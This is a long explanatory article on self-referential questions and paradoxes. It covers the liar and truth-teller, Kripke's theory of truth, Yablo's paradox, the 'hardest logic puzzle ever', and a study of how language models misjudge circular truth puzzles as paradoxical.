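# Self-reference paradoxes and the limits of answering questions about oneself

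## Questions about their own answers

A self-referential question is one whose correct answer depends on the answer, belief or behaviour of whoever has to answer it. A simple example is "Will you answer no to this question?" Such questions are closely related to the liar paradox, the ancient puzzle about a man who says that he is lying. Philosophers and logicians study these questions because they limit what a person, a formal system or a program can truthfully state about itself. A *reasoner* is anything, including these three, that forms beliefs or gives answers by some procedure. The *answerer* is the reasoner who is asked a given question.

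### Two questions and two sentences

Suppose that Anna always tries to speak the truth, may reply only "yes" or "no", and must reply exactly once. Someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" If she replies "yes", she has said that she will answer no, but she has answered yes, so her reply is false. If she replies "no", she has said that she will not answer no, but she has just done so, and her reply is false again. Better information would not help her, because either reply is false even if she knows for certain beforehand which one she will give.

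Changing "no" to "yes" gives the question "Will you answer yes to this question?" If Anna replies "yes", she states that she will answer yes, which is true. If she replies "no", she states that she will not answer yes, which is also true. Nothing in the question favours either reply. We will call the original question the no-question and this one the yes-question.

A perfect liar has the reverse problem, since both answers to the no-question are false and both answers to the yes-question are true. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) uses this to tell apart three gods. One always speaks truly, one always speaks falsely, and one chooses his reply by tossing a coin. All three reply "ja" or "da", and the questioner does not know which word means yes. When asked "Are you going to answer 'ja' to this question?", the truthful god cannot reply if "ja" means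 no, and the lying god cannot reply if "ja" means yes. In the paper, the head of a god who cannot reply explodes. The god with the coin can always reply because he is not trying to make his replies true or false. The problem therefore requires both a question about the reply and an answerer whose replies must have a fixed relation to the truth.

Both patterns also occur in plain statements, where there is no question to answer. The *liar sentence*, "This sentence is not true", matches the no-question. If it is true, then its content holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, then its content again holds, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) contrasts the liar sentence with the *truth-teller*, "This sentence is true", which produces no contradiction. If the truth-teller is true, its content holds, and if it is not true, its content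 fails. Both suppositions are coherent and no further fact decides between them, as with the yes-question.

The liar sentence uses "not true" instead of "false", which rules out one reply. Someone faced with "This sentence is false" might reply that it is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out that this reply does not work for the liar sentence, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is still not true, as the liar sentence states.

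### Having a truth value and giving an answer

Anna's case differs from the liar sentence because her answer is an act that helps settle what is true, whereas a sentence only has or lacks a truth value. Once she has said "yes", it is a fact that she did not answer no, and a bystander can report without contradiction that she said something false. The rules gave her no way to avoid this error (whether she could have kept silent is discussed later). A bystander can't treat the liar sentence the same way, because there is no act to wait for and then describe.

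A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, gives an example of a question closer to the liar sentence: "Is the answer to this question 'no'?" This question is about its correct answer, whatever anyone replies, whereas the no-question is about Anna. If the correct answer is "yes", then it is "no", and if it is "no", then it is "yes". The contradiction is there even if nobody replies.

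The same post describes a paradox that arises from a person's action, without anyone asserting anything. A person follows a flowchart whose first box contains a question about whether he is caught in an endless loop. The "yes" arrow leads to the end, and the "no" arrow leads back to the start. He can take either arrow, but taking it makes that answer wrong. If he takes "yes", he stops, so he was not in a loop and should have taken "no". If he takes "no", he returns to the same question with the same reasons, takes "no" again, and goes on for ever, so he should have taken "yes".

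The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Paradoxes* describes an ancient version, the puzzle of the Crocodile. A crocodile has stolen a child and promises to return her if her father correctly guesses whether it will. The father guesses that it will not. If the crocodile keeps the child, the guess was right and the promise obliges it to return her. If it returns her, the guess was wrong and the promise did not require it to.

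The closest medieval precedent for the no-question comes from an exercise called obligations, in which one disputant proposes statements and the other must respond under strict rules, with answers such as conceding or denying. Thomas Bradwardine, an English logician of the early fourteenth century, discussed the proposal "Something proposed is denied by you". If this is the only statement proposed and the respondent denies it, he has denied something proposed, so he has denied a truth. If he concedes it, he has denied nothing, so he has conceded a falsehood. Anna faces the same problem, with "yes" and "no" in place of "concede" and "deny".

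Some of Bradwardine's predecessors tried to dissolve the liar paradox using the difference between words and acts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Insolubles*, Stephen Read and Paul Vincent Spade describe a theory that separated the "signified act", which is what the liar says he is doing, from the "exercised act", which is what he is really doing. One adherent held that a man who says only that he is lying is really speaking the truth. Read and Spade add that historians do not yet understand the details well. The distinction looks more useful for the no-question than for the liar sentence, since the no-question is explicitly about the exercised act, namely which word Anna will utter.

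### What a reasoner can lose

Anna is not truthful, but truthfulness is only one property we might want in a reasoner. Four terms let us state exactly what is lost.

- A *consistent reasoner* never asserts both a claim and its denial. A man who insists that it is raining in Oslo, and never says that it is not, is consistent on the point even if Oslo is dry.
- A *complete reasoner* gives an answer to every question in its range. A line judge who calls every ball in or out is complete, however bad the calls.
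- A *sound reasoner* makes only true assertions. A witness whose whole testimony is "The door was open" is sound if the door was open, though she leaves nearly everything else unanswered.
- A *fixed point* is a value that a function returns unchanged. Zero is a fixed point of doubling, because twice zero is zero.

Every sound reasoner is consistent, since a claim and its denial cannot both be true. But a consistent reasoner need not be sound, as the man in the Oslo example shows. The logician Raymond Smullyan, whose puzzle book *Forever Undecided* explores belief and proof through imaginary reasoners, uses "accurate" to mean much the same as "sound". He calls a system of beliefs incomplete if there is at least one proposition for which the reasoner will never believe either it or its denial.

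Fixed points connect these virtues to Anna's questions. If the answerer gives a reply *r*, let *f*(*r*) be the reply that is then correct. An answerer who wants to speak truly is looking for a fixed point of *f*, a reply that is correct once she has given it. For the no-question, *f*(yes) = no and *f*(no) = yes, so *f* has no fixed point. For the yes-question, *f*(yes) = yes and *f*(no) = no, so both replies are fixed points.

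Logicians use the term "fixed point" for sentences as well as for answers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the liar, the liar sentence is a fixed point of "not true" because it is equivalent to the statement that the liar sentence is not true. Such fixed points are easy to construct in English, as in the five-word sentence "This sentence is not true." But the liar sentence lacks a truth value that stays the same when "not" is applied to it.

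Anna cannot be both sound and complete on the no-question, because she can stay sound only by leaving it unanswered. She also risks inconsistency. If she replies "yes" and then honestly reports what she did, she has asserted both that she would answer no and that she did not. Her predicament is an instance of the subject's central problem, which is to determine which of these virtues a reasoner must give up when it answers questions about itself, and under what conditions.

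When a paradox arises depends on the reasoner as much as on the words. Smullyan imagines an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never know that I am a knight." Smullyan observes that if the visitor is dead, the remark is simply true and the native is a knight. There is also no problem if the visitor is deaf, or hears the remark but doesn't think it through. The problem arises when the visitor can follow an argument and believes the rules of the island. Such a visitor can work out that the native must be a knight, and knowing this makes the remark false.

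The outcome also depends on what the reasoner assumes about itself. Smullyan changes the remark to "You will never believe I'm a knight" and shows that a logically competent visitor who is convinced he is infallible will end up with a false belief. The argument doesn't apply to a visitor who doesn't assume he is infallible.

### Harmless self-reference

Most self-reference creates no paradox. The answer to "Is this question in English?" is "yes" whoever replies and whatever they say, because the wording is fixed before anyone replies. "This sentence contains four words", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is false, since it contains five. Self-reference is also common in ordinary talk. An essay in Nautilus mentions a person who says he is groggy and does not know what he is talking about, and a Carly Simon song that is about a man and accuses him of thinking so.

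Questions about one's own reply can be manageable. "Will you answer this question out loud?" has one correct spoken answer, "yes". The Raberns give a stranger case, "Are you going to answer this question with a lie?" Both a truthful person and a liar must say "no", the first because he is not going to lie, and the second because he is going to lie and will not admit it.

Banning self-reference is a poor solution to the paradoxes. Some medieval logicians held that no term in a statement could stand for the statement in which it occurs. Their contemporaries reasonably objected that this would also rule out statements that refer to themselves harmlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Read and Spade illustrates the objection with "This sentence has five words", which is obviously true. Other logicians, including William of Ockham, banned self-reference only where it leads to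 paradox. That narrower ban risks being empty, because applying it requires an independent way to recognise the paradoxical cases.

Looking for statements that mention themselves is also not enough to find every paradox. Suppose Socrates says only "What Plato is saying is false", and Plato says only "What Socrates is saying is true". Neither man mentions his own words. But if Socrates's statement is true, then Plato's is false, which makes Socrates's false. If Socrates's statement is false, then Plato's is true, which makes Socrates's true.

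### A short history

The liar paradox goes back at least to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, though Read and Spade note that the ancient source credits him only with discussing it. In the following century the Stoic Chrysippus wrote a series of works on it, almost all of them now lost. The earliest known statement in the Latin West may be that of Adam of Balsham, who in 1132 listed "whether he who says he lies asserts truly" among kinds of yes/no question. He offered no solution and gave no sign of having noticed a problem. Later logicians did notice it, and called such puzzles *insolubilia*, or "insolubles". By the early 1320s Bradwardine could list eight current views besides his own, and later in the century the French philosopher John Buridan devoted a chapter of his *Sophismata* to insolubles. Logicians in the Islamic world argued over the liar too. *The Liar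 Paradox in the Islamic World* reports that it became a standard example there in the thirteenth century, and that two rivals, al-Dashtakī and al-Dawānī, each wrote separate treatises on it at the end of the fifteenth. The medieval Latin authors do not seem to have felt that insolubles put logic itself in crisis. Mathematicians began to feel this around 1900, when those who hoped to build their whole subject on set theory found similar contradictions inside it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel replaced the liar's "not true" with "not provable", and used the resulting sentence to show that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a machine could list, leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. Alfred Tarski, working on truth in the same years, seems to have concluded that the everyday notion of truth is incoherent and that science needs a better one.

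## How to tell a paradoxical question from a solvable one

William of Ockham banned self-reference only in paradoxical cases, so he needed an independent way to recognise them. For a finite group of statements about one another's truth, a short calculation can do this. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), a study of how language models judge such groups, sets out the calculation as a system of equations.

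### Counting solutions

Each statement gets a letter for its value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and an equation that sets the letter equal to the value of the statement's content. If the content is "B is true", the right-hand side is *b*. If it is "B is false", the right-hand side is 1 − *b*. "And" becomes multiplication, since a product of zeros and ones is 1 only when every factor is 1. The liar sentence gives *x* = 1 − *x*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The truth-teller gives *x* = *x*, which both satisfy.

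With several statements, *x* is the list of their truth values, the right-hand sides together form a function *F*, and the system is *x* = *F*(*x*). A solution is a fixed point of *F*. It is also a *consistent assignment*, which gives every statement the truth value its content requires. One can answer a question about one of the statements by finding all the solutions and checking the statement's value in each.

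- If there are no solutions, the question is *paradoxical*.
- If the statement is true in some solutions and false in others, the question is *underdetermined*.
- If the statement has the same value in every solution, the question is *determinate*, and that value is the answer.

If 1 stands for the reply "yes" and 0 for "no", Anna's no-question has the same equation as the liar sentence, and her yes-question has that of the truth-teller.

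A question can be determinate even when the system has more than one solution. Suppose Peter says only "What I am saying is true", and Quentin says "What Peter is saying is either true or not true". Peter's statement can be either true or not true without contradiction, so there are two solutions, but Quentin is right in both.

Bae gives an example with three speakers that looks like a paradox but is not one. A says that B's statement is true, B says that C's statement is false, and C says that A's statement is false and B's is true. The equations are *a* = *b*, *b* = 1 − *c* and *c* = (1 − *a*)*b*. There are only eight ways to assign the values, so we can check them all.

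| Assigned values (A, B, C) | Values the contents require (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| false, false, false | false, true, false |
| false, false, true | false, false, false |
| false, true, false | true, true, true |
| false, true, true | true, false, true |
| true, false, false | false, true, false |
| true, false, true | false, false, false |
| **true, true, false** | **true, true, false** |
| true, true, true | true, false, false |

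The two columns agree in only one row, so A and B are right and C is wrong. Algebra gives the same answer faster. Since *a* = *b*, the third equation becomes *c* = (1 − *a*)*a*, which is 0 whether *a* is 0 or 1. C is therefore wrong, so B is right, and so A is right.

When each speaker in a ring calls the next speaker's statement true or false and says nothing else, counting how many times someone says "false" shows whether there is a paradox. An odd count gives a paradox, because following the references once round the ring reverses the first speaker's truth value. Socrates and Plato formed such a ring, with one "false" between them. An even count gives two solutions. In the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, two sentences each call the other false, so either one can be true if the other is not. Three sentences in such a ring have no solution. This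 method doesn't apply to the three speakers above, because C's statement joins two claims with "and".

### Letting the values settle

Most people who met these three speakers would work step by step rather than list eight assignments. They would ask whether A is right, see that this depends on B, then ask about B, and so on. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) turned this step-by-step method into an exact definition.

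Kripke imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who does not yet understand it. We tell him that he may call a sentence true exactly when he may assert the sentence itself. He is willing to assert that snow is white, so he can now assert that "Snow is white" is true. If he also knows that an issue of the New York *Daily News* printed "Snow is white", he can assert that some sentence in that issue is true, and then that this assertion is itself true. A sentence is *grounded* if it gets a truth value at some stage of this process, which builds step by step from statements that do not mention truth.

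For a finite system the process runs in rounds. Every statement starts as unknown, and each round evaluates all the statements using the values from the round before. Kripke takes his rules for unknown values from the logician Stephen Kleene. Under Kleene's "strong" rules, "P and Q" is false as soon as one part is false, even if the other part is still unknown. "P or Q" is true as soon as one part is true. "Not P" stays unknown for as long as P does. A later round can fill in an unknown value but can never change a known one, so the process has to stop. With *n* statements it stops within *n* rounds, because each round that changes anything settles at least one more statement. (Kripke's own languages have infinitely many sentences, and there the process may need to continue even after infinitely many rounds.)

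Applying these rules to the three speakers leaves all their values unknown after every round, because A's value depends on B's, B's depends on C's, and C's depends on both A's and B's. The system is ungrounded, yet it has exactly one consistent assignment. Bae compares this with the equation *x* = 2*x* − 3. Repeatedly replacing *x* with 2*x* − 3 never ends, but *x* = 3 solves the equation.

Guessing values and repeatedly correcting them does not help either. Suppose we start with all three speakers wrong and recompute all three values at once, as in the right-hand column of the table. After one step, only B is right. After the next, all three are right, then only A, then only B again, and the cycle repeats forever. Seven of the eight possible starting points lead into this cycle, and the eighth is the solution itself.

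Statements that refer to each other can still be definitely true or false. In Kripke's example from the Watergate scandal, John Dean, President Nixon's former White House lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Suppose Dean has also made one ordinary true statement about Watergate. That is enough to make Nixon's sweeping remark false, whether or not Dean's is true. If all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are also false, Dean's sweeping remark is true.

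The liar sentence and the truth-teller both stay unknown in this process, so groundedness alone cannot separate them. Kripke separates them by letting the process begin with some values assigned. The truth-teller keeps whichever value we give it at the start, true or false, through every round, while the liar sentence keeps neither. A fixed point is a set of values that another round would leave unchanged, and Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The truth-teller is therefore ungrounded but not paradoxical. Kripke also mentions the sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true", which resembles the case of the three speakers. It is ungrounded, but true is the only value it can keep.

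The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Take a liar sentence, L, together with the statement "Snow is white or L is true". L's equation has no solution, so the system has none, and every question about it is paradoxical by the counting method. By Kleene's rules the statement about snow is true, because its first half is true. This is surely the better verdict, since a single liar sentence should not be able to make every other statement in the system paradoxical. A sensible procedure is to run the rounds first, keep whatever they settle, and then solve only the remaining equations that the statement in question depends on. This gives the right answer about snow and also about A, B and C. Theories of the liar disagree on whether a statement that stays unknown forever really lacks a truth value.

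### Why the wording is not enough

Applying either test requires knowing the facts as well as the wording. Suppose Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false", and Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Kripke shows that these ordinary political remarks can form a paradox, even though neither speaker mentions his own words.

To put numbers on his example, suppose that this is Jones's only remark about Watergate and that Nixon has made ten others besides the one about Jones. If six of the ten are false, then most of Nixon's eleven assertions are false whether or not the eleventh is, so Jones is right, and so is Nixon about Jones. If only four of the ten are false, at most five of the eleven can be, so Jones is wrong, and so is Nixon about Jones. But if exactly five are false, Jones is right exactly when Nixon's remark about him is false, and Nixon's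 remark is true exactly when Jones is right. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the equations are *j* = 1 − *n* and *n* = *j*, which have no solution.

Nothing in the grammar or meaning of the two remarks distinguishes this case from the harmless ones. The speakers may also be unaware of the paradox, since neither may know how many of Nixon's assertions are false. Kripke calls ordinary talk about truth "risky" and concludes that no filter can remove paradoxical sentences by inspecting them and still keep all the good ones.

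Experts can miss these paradoxes too. Kripke retells a story in which Bertrand Russell, who had discovered some of the best-known paradoxes in logic, asked his fellow philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only false thing Moore had ever said. Russell apparently didn't notice that if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was true if and only if it was false.

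The same thing can happen to a question about the answerer's own behaviour. If Anna is asked at eleven o'clock "Will the word you say at noon be 'no'?", she can make a prediction and try to get it right. But if the conversation is delayed so that her reply is itself the word she says at noon, she faces the no-question. To avoid such questions, an answerer would have to know enough about the circumstances to write down the equations, because a list of forbidden wordings isn't enough.

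### Paradox without a circle

In a finite system, a paradox requires a circle of reference. If no chain of references returns to a statement it has already passed through, every chain ends at statements that do not mention the truth of others, and the truth values of the rest can be worked out from those. *Paradox without Self-Reference*, a short 1993 note by the American philosopher Stephen Yablo, offered a counterexample to philosophers' long-held assumption that something similar was true in general. It uses an infinite list on which every sentence is "All later sentences on this list are untrue". Since "later" refers to different sentences at each place on the list, each sentence is about the ones after it and never about itself.

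Suppose one sentence on the list is true, for instance the fifth. Then the sixth sentence is untrue, and so are all the sentences after it. But that is what the sixth sentence states, so it is both true and untrue, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every sentence on the list, so none of them is true. But then all the sentences after the fifth are untrue, so the fifth is true after all.

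The paradox disappears if we stop the list after a thousand sentences. The last one is then true because no sentences follow it, and the other 999 are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an endless list would also be consistent if each sentence referred to only finitely many later ones.

Graham Priest, a philosopher who holds that all such paradoxes share one structure, replied in 1997 that Yablo's list is circular. Nobody can write out infinitely many sentences, so we understand the list through a single formula with a gap for a number. Priest paraphrases this formula as "no number greater than *x* satisfies this predicate". The formula refers to itself much as the liar sentence does.

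The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the formula is circular in this sense, but doubts that the circularity explains the paradox. In arithmetic, every formula with a gap for a number is provably circular in the same sense, and most of them lead to no paradox. The logician Roy Cook has also built a version without such a formula, in which each sentence is an infinitely long conjunction, such as "S2 is false and S3 is false and S4 is false" and so on. Priest had already objected to this sort of construction, arguing that a finite reasoner never goes through infinitely many steps and knows the result only through a uniform rule that covers them all.

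Ketland (2005) gives Priest some support by proving that, in ordinary first-order arithmetic, the infinitely many individual sentences do not lead to a contradiction. Deriving one requires either a single general statement that covers the whole list or a rule of inference with infinitely many premises. On the other side, *Yablo without Gödel* (Zhang and Halbach, 2016) derives the paradox without the diagonal lemma, the theorem logicians normally use to construct self-referential sentences in arithmetic. The proof needs only a principle connecting a sentence with the claim that it is true, and an ordering that behaves like "later than" on an endless list. This makes it harder to blame the paradox on the usual method of constructing self-referential sentences, but it doesn't answer Priest's point that a finite reasoner can grasp the list only through some general description.

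The disagreement is partly about the word "circular", and Cook's other results suggest that its definition matters less than it seems. His method "unwinds" a circular system into an endless list that is paradoxical exactly when the original is. The liar sentence, for example, unwinds into Yablo's list. A pair of sentences that each state that the other is false has two consistent assignments, and so does the list it unwinds into. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many logicians suspect that every paradoxical pattern of reference contains either a circle or something like Yablo's list, but so far they have proved this only for certain kinds of pattern.

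### Phantom paradoxes in language models

A reasoner that knows about the liar paradox can see a paradox where there is none. Bae calls such mistakes *phantom paradoxes* and measured how often language models make them.

An earlier test of language models, *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024), used unfinished self-referential sentences such as "The number of words in this sentence is". The fragment has eight words, but the correct ending is "nine" because the ending adds a word. Each of the 200 test items paired an ending that is correct once added (a fixed point, like a stable reply for Anna) with one that is correct only until it is added. None of the items contained a circle of truth like that of A, B and C. Untrained human annotators scored between 89% and 93%. GPT-4, the only model that consistently did significantly better than guessing, scored in the 60% range.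 The models did about as badly on control questions about the wording of some other sentence, so much of their difficulty was probably with tasks such as counting words and letters. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

Researchers have often given language models puzzles about knights and knaves. Bae points out that these puzzles are all circular, so a model's errors may come from the circularity or from the difficulty of the puzzle. To separate the two, Bae generated 144 circular systems of four, five or six statements and solved each by checking every assignment of truth values. The main comparison uses the 56 systems that have exactly one solution and whose non-circular counterparts have the same solution. The prompt explained the rules and asked whether a given statement was TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED or INCONSISTENT. INCONSISTENT means that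 no consistent assignment exists, so it is always the wrong answer for these 56 systems.

Each circular system had a "grounded twin" with nearly the same wording, in which constants replace the references that close the circle. For the three speakers, we could replace C's references to A and B with the constant TRUE, the value that A and B have in the solution. C would then say that TRUE is false and that TRUE is true, so C is false. C's value settles in the first round, B's in the second and A's in the third, and all three values are the same as before.

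Bae tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Every system was worded in two ways, one about true and false utterances and one about registers that are on or off, so each model gave 112 answers about circular systems and 112 about their twins.

| Model | INCONSISTENT, circular | INCONSISTENT, twin | Correct, circular | Correct, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69 | 5 | 19 | 79 |
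| Llama-3.2-11B | 62 | 49 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 9 | 34 | 93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 1 | 72 | 110 |

On average, the models answered INCONSISTENT 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular systems than for their twins (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). They answered correctly for 32% of the circular systems and 72% of the twins. All four models answered INCONSISTENT more often for the circular systems, but the difference was not statistically significant for Llama-3.2-11B, which often gave that answer for the twins too.

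Strange wording does not explain the result. Every model assigned each circular system a higher probability per word-piece than its twin, so the circular text was, if anything, less surprising. The gap was 37.1 points when Bae compared circular systems only with non-circular ones to which the model assigned about the same probability. The word "true" does not explain the result either, since the gap was similar in both wordings, at 29.9 points for utterances and 32.1 for registers.

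Bae also rewrote each of the 56 systems as a list of constraints on bits, for instance that A must be 0, or C must be 0, or D must be 1. These have the same solutions but do not mention truth. The models answered INCONSISTENT 36.4 points less often than for the circular versions, but they gave the correct answer only 18% of the time, and their most common error was UNDERDETERMINED. On the 36 systems that have no solution, they correctly answered INCONSISTENT for 16% of the constraint versions and 64% of the circular ones. The new format seems mostly to have made the models less likely to give that answer, whether or not it was right. This weakens the comparison as evidence that mentioning truth causes the error, although the presentation clearly matters a great deal.

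The 64% overstates how well the models recognized contradictions, because they also answered INCONSISTENT for 43% of the circular systems that have solutions. Because three quarters of the circular systems in the full set had solutions, about two thirds of the models' reports of a contradiction in a circular system were wrong.

Bae proposes that the models do something like follow the references from one statement to the next, and treat a value that never settles as a sign of contradiction. The main test cannot fully establish this, because every circular system among the 56 is also ungrounded, and either property could be responsible. A smaller test in ordinary English separates the two by comparing grounded with ungrounded self-reference. The models answered INCONSISTENT 23.4 points more often for the ungrounded items. One type of ungrounded item had the form "Both are the case: this very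 sentence is true; this very sentence is false". Its equation is *x* = *x*(1 − *x*), whose only solution is 0, so the sentence is simply false. Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate of the four models, answered INCONSISTENT for all eight items of this type. This mistake is understandable because the sentence's content is a contradiction, but a sentence with contradictory content can be false without being paradoxical. For the items that began "At least one is the case", whose only consistent value is true, the gap was just 9.4 points and came entirely from one model. This test therefore gives Bae's explanation only modest support.

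Bae also recorded each model's internal state as it read true and false sums, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", and used the average difference between the states for true and false sums as a gauge of truth. Bae then took a reading at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. For the twins, the gauge distinguished true statements from false ones with a score of 0.69 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.44 to 0.51 for the circular systems and 0.52 to 0.60 for the constraint versions. The constraint versions rarely led to INCONSISTENT answers, so an unreadable value is not enough to produce a phantom paradox. The results did not support two other predictions, about how much the later layers revise their state and how widely attention spreads over the text. The gauge can miss a value that the model represents in some other way or works out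 later while writing its answer.

When Bae asked the models 256 of the questions again, one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of the answers stayed the same, but the gap between circular systems and twins did not shrink. The hypothesis came from a small pilot, and Bae decided on the main tests before collecting the answers used in them.

All four models are small or old compared with the leading systems of 2026. Bae tested no closed models and none that specialise in reasoning, and notes that these may behave differently. There is some reason to expect this, since the most accurate model in the study made far fewer of these errors than the others. A program of a few lines can solve a system of six statements by checking all 64 possible assignments. When policies, specifications or legal rules refer to one another, Bae therefore recommends restating them as constraints and giving them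 to an external solver, rather than relying on the language model alone. Bae also advises that tests of paradoxes include circular systems that have a solution. Otherwise a model can get full marks by answering "paradox" whenever one statement is about the truth of another.

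## What a truthful answerer can reply

After Anna has answered "yes" to the no-question, a bystander can truthfully say, "No, she didn't answer no." If she had answered "no", the bystander could truthfully have said "yes". The question has a correct answer in either case, but only Anna could not have given it. Whether a question is unanswerable can therefore depend on who has to answer it.

### Asking someone else

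Hehner (2017), in *Objective and Subjective Specifications*, illustrates this with the question "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?", which must be answered "yes" or "no". If Carol says "yes", she is saying that "no" is the correct answer for her, so "yes" is wrong. If she says "no", she is saying that she cannot correctly answer "no". Hehner concludes that Carol is wrong either way, but that someone else, Dave, can correctly answer "no".

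He compares this with the request "Lift Bob". Hercules can do it easily, but Alice is not strong enough. Bob can't do it either, but more strength would not help him, since nobody can lift himself. Carol is in Bob's position, even though she may be as clever as Dave and know everything he knows.

*Does the halting problem place an actual limit on computation* (Olcott, 2023) quotes an earlier version of Anna's no-question, which Daryl McCullough posted to an internet discussion group on logic in 2004. McCullough imagined asking a man called Jack for a truthful yes or no to "Will Jack's answer to this question be no?" Because the question uses Jack's name instead of "you", we can put the same words to other people.

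Jack's question is the better example, because the word "correctly" in Carol's brings back the liar paradox. If Jack says "no", he has said something false, and a bystander who says "yes" contradicts him. But Carol and Dave can both say "no" to Carol's question, and both would mean that Carol cannot correctly answer "no". If this is true when Dave says it, it should also be true when Carol does. But then she has correctly answered "no", which makes it false. Hehner has the same problem when he changes the question to "Can anyone correctly answer 'no' to this question?" He argues that nobody can, so the correct answer is "no", and then notices that he has just given it. He avoids the contradiction by excluding himself from the possible answerers, which is hard to defend, since "anyone" should include him.

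Olcott draws the stronger conclusion from these cases that a question is itself incorrect when the person asked has no correct answer to give. Olcott treats the same words put to someone else as a different question, much as "Are you a little girl?" is a different question for each person asked. The comparison does not fit Jack's case, because "Jack" refers to the same person no matter who is asked. If Jack and the bystander were answering different questions, they could both be right, but their answers contradict each other and only the bystander is right.

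### A third outcome

A questioner can make use of an unanswerable question. In the puzzle of the three gods who say "ja" and "da", the task is to find out which god is which by asking three yes/no questions, each of a single god. The puzzle comes from the logician George Boolos, who in 1996 called it the hardest logic puzzle ever. He credited Smullyan with the original puzzle and the computer scientist John McCarthy with the idea of hiding which word means yes.

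The question about answering "ja" can make either the truthful god's head or the liar's explode, depending on what "ja" means, so the questioner can't tell from an explosion which god it was. Rabern and Rabern solve this by asking a god whether he will answer with the word that means no in his language. Only the truthful god's head explodes, whatever "ja" means. If the god survives, the questioner asks whether he will answer with the word that means yes, which makes only the liar's head explode. A god who survives both questions is the one with the coin, provided that the coin decides which word he says.

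The three gods can be arranged in six ways, and two questions with only yes or no as outcomes can distinguish at most four. The Raberns point out that a question that might explode a god's head has a third possible outcome, so this limit doesn't rule out identifying all three gods with two questions.

The Raberns demonstrate this with three simpler gods, Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus, who always tell the truth and answer in English. The questioner doesn't know which god is which, but the gods do. He asks god A, "Is it the case that (you will answer no and B is Zephyr) or B is Eurus?" They call their result about this question the "tempered liar lemma".

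- If B is Eurus, the part after "or" is true. That makes the whole true whatever A says, so A answers "yes".
- If B is Aeolus, the part after "or" is false. So is the part in brackets, because B isn't Zephyr. A answers "no".
- If B is Zephyr, the part after "or" is false, and the part in brackets is true exactly when A answers "no". The whole question now amounts to "Will you answer no?", and A's head explodes.

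Each outcome fits only one identity for B, so the questioner learns who B is from a single question. He then picks one of the other two names and asks B whether C has that name. B is always available, since only A's head was at risk.

Whether the tempered liar question is paradoxical depends on a fact that its wording leaves open, as with Jones and Nixon. The questioner uses this by making the question paradoxical under only one of the three possibilities, then seeing whether a paradox results.

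To use the method on Boolos's own gods, the Raberns put the question inside another one, of the form "If I asked you this in your current mental state, would you say 'ja'?" A god who can reply to such a question says "ja" exactly when the correct answer to the inner question is yes. The liar would lie about the inner question and then lies about what he would say, so the two lies cancel out. For a similar reason, it doesn't matter whether "ja" means yes or no. Inside the quotation marks, "this question" would refer only to the inner question, so the Raberns name the whole question "Query-1" and have the inner part ask about the god's answer to Query-1.

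Gabriel Uzquiano closed this loophole in 2010. He first solved the Raberns' harder version of the puzzle in two questions, then proposed a new version in which the random god rolls a three-sided die and says "ja", says "da" or stays silent, so silence no longer shows that a god was trying to speak truly or falsely. Wheeler and Barahona (2012), in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, proved that Uzquiano's version needs three questions and that three are enough.

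Two questions are not enough. Let A be the first god questioned. In two of the six arrangements, A is the random god, who could produce any of the three outcomes, so no outcome rules out either arrangement. The other four arrangements share the same three outcomes, so at least one outcome is consistent with two of them. After that outcome, four arrangements remain possible, and a second question has only three outcomes, too few to distinguish them all.

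In their three-question solution, Wheeler and Barahona begin by asking A whether his reply to "Is Lisbon south of Oxford?" would match B's. The question is not circular, but if B is the random god, A stays silent because he can't know what B would say. This method fails if the other two gods can foresee what the random god will say. For that case, Wheeler and Barahona return to self-reference and, following Uzquiano, ask A a question about his own reply that he cannot answer if B is the random god.

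Some authors consider all this cheating. Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos’ Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in its purest form*, insist that every god must always answer, which excludes questions that a god might be unable to answer. *All Solutions to the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever*, a draft paper, similarly requires that each question have a correct answer for any god in any circumstances. This is a fair reading of the puzzle, and whoever sets a puzzle may choose its rules, but a person in conversation can't control what others ask. The tempered liar question has an ordinary answer in two cases out of three, and only someone who knows who B is can tell which case applies. So a truthful answerer still needs a way to respond when neither "yes" nor "no" is true.

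### Leaving the permitted words

If we relax the rules Anna must follow, she has several ways out. Which ones work depends on whether the question is about the word "no" or about any negative reply, meaning one that denies what the question asks, in whatever words. The table shows whether each response to each question is true.

| Anna's response | "Will you answer with the word 'no'?" | "Will you give a negative reply?" | "Will you give a negative reply or stay silent?" |
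|---|---|---|---|
| "Nope" | true | false | false |
| "I cannot answer that truthfully" | true | true | true |
| Silence | asserts nothing | asserts nothing | asserts nothing |

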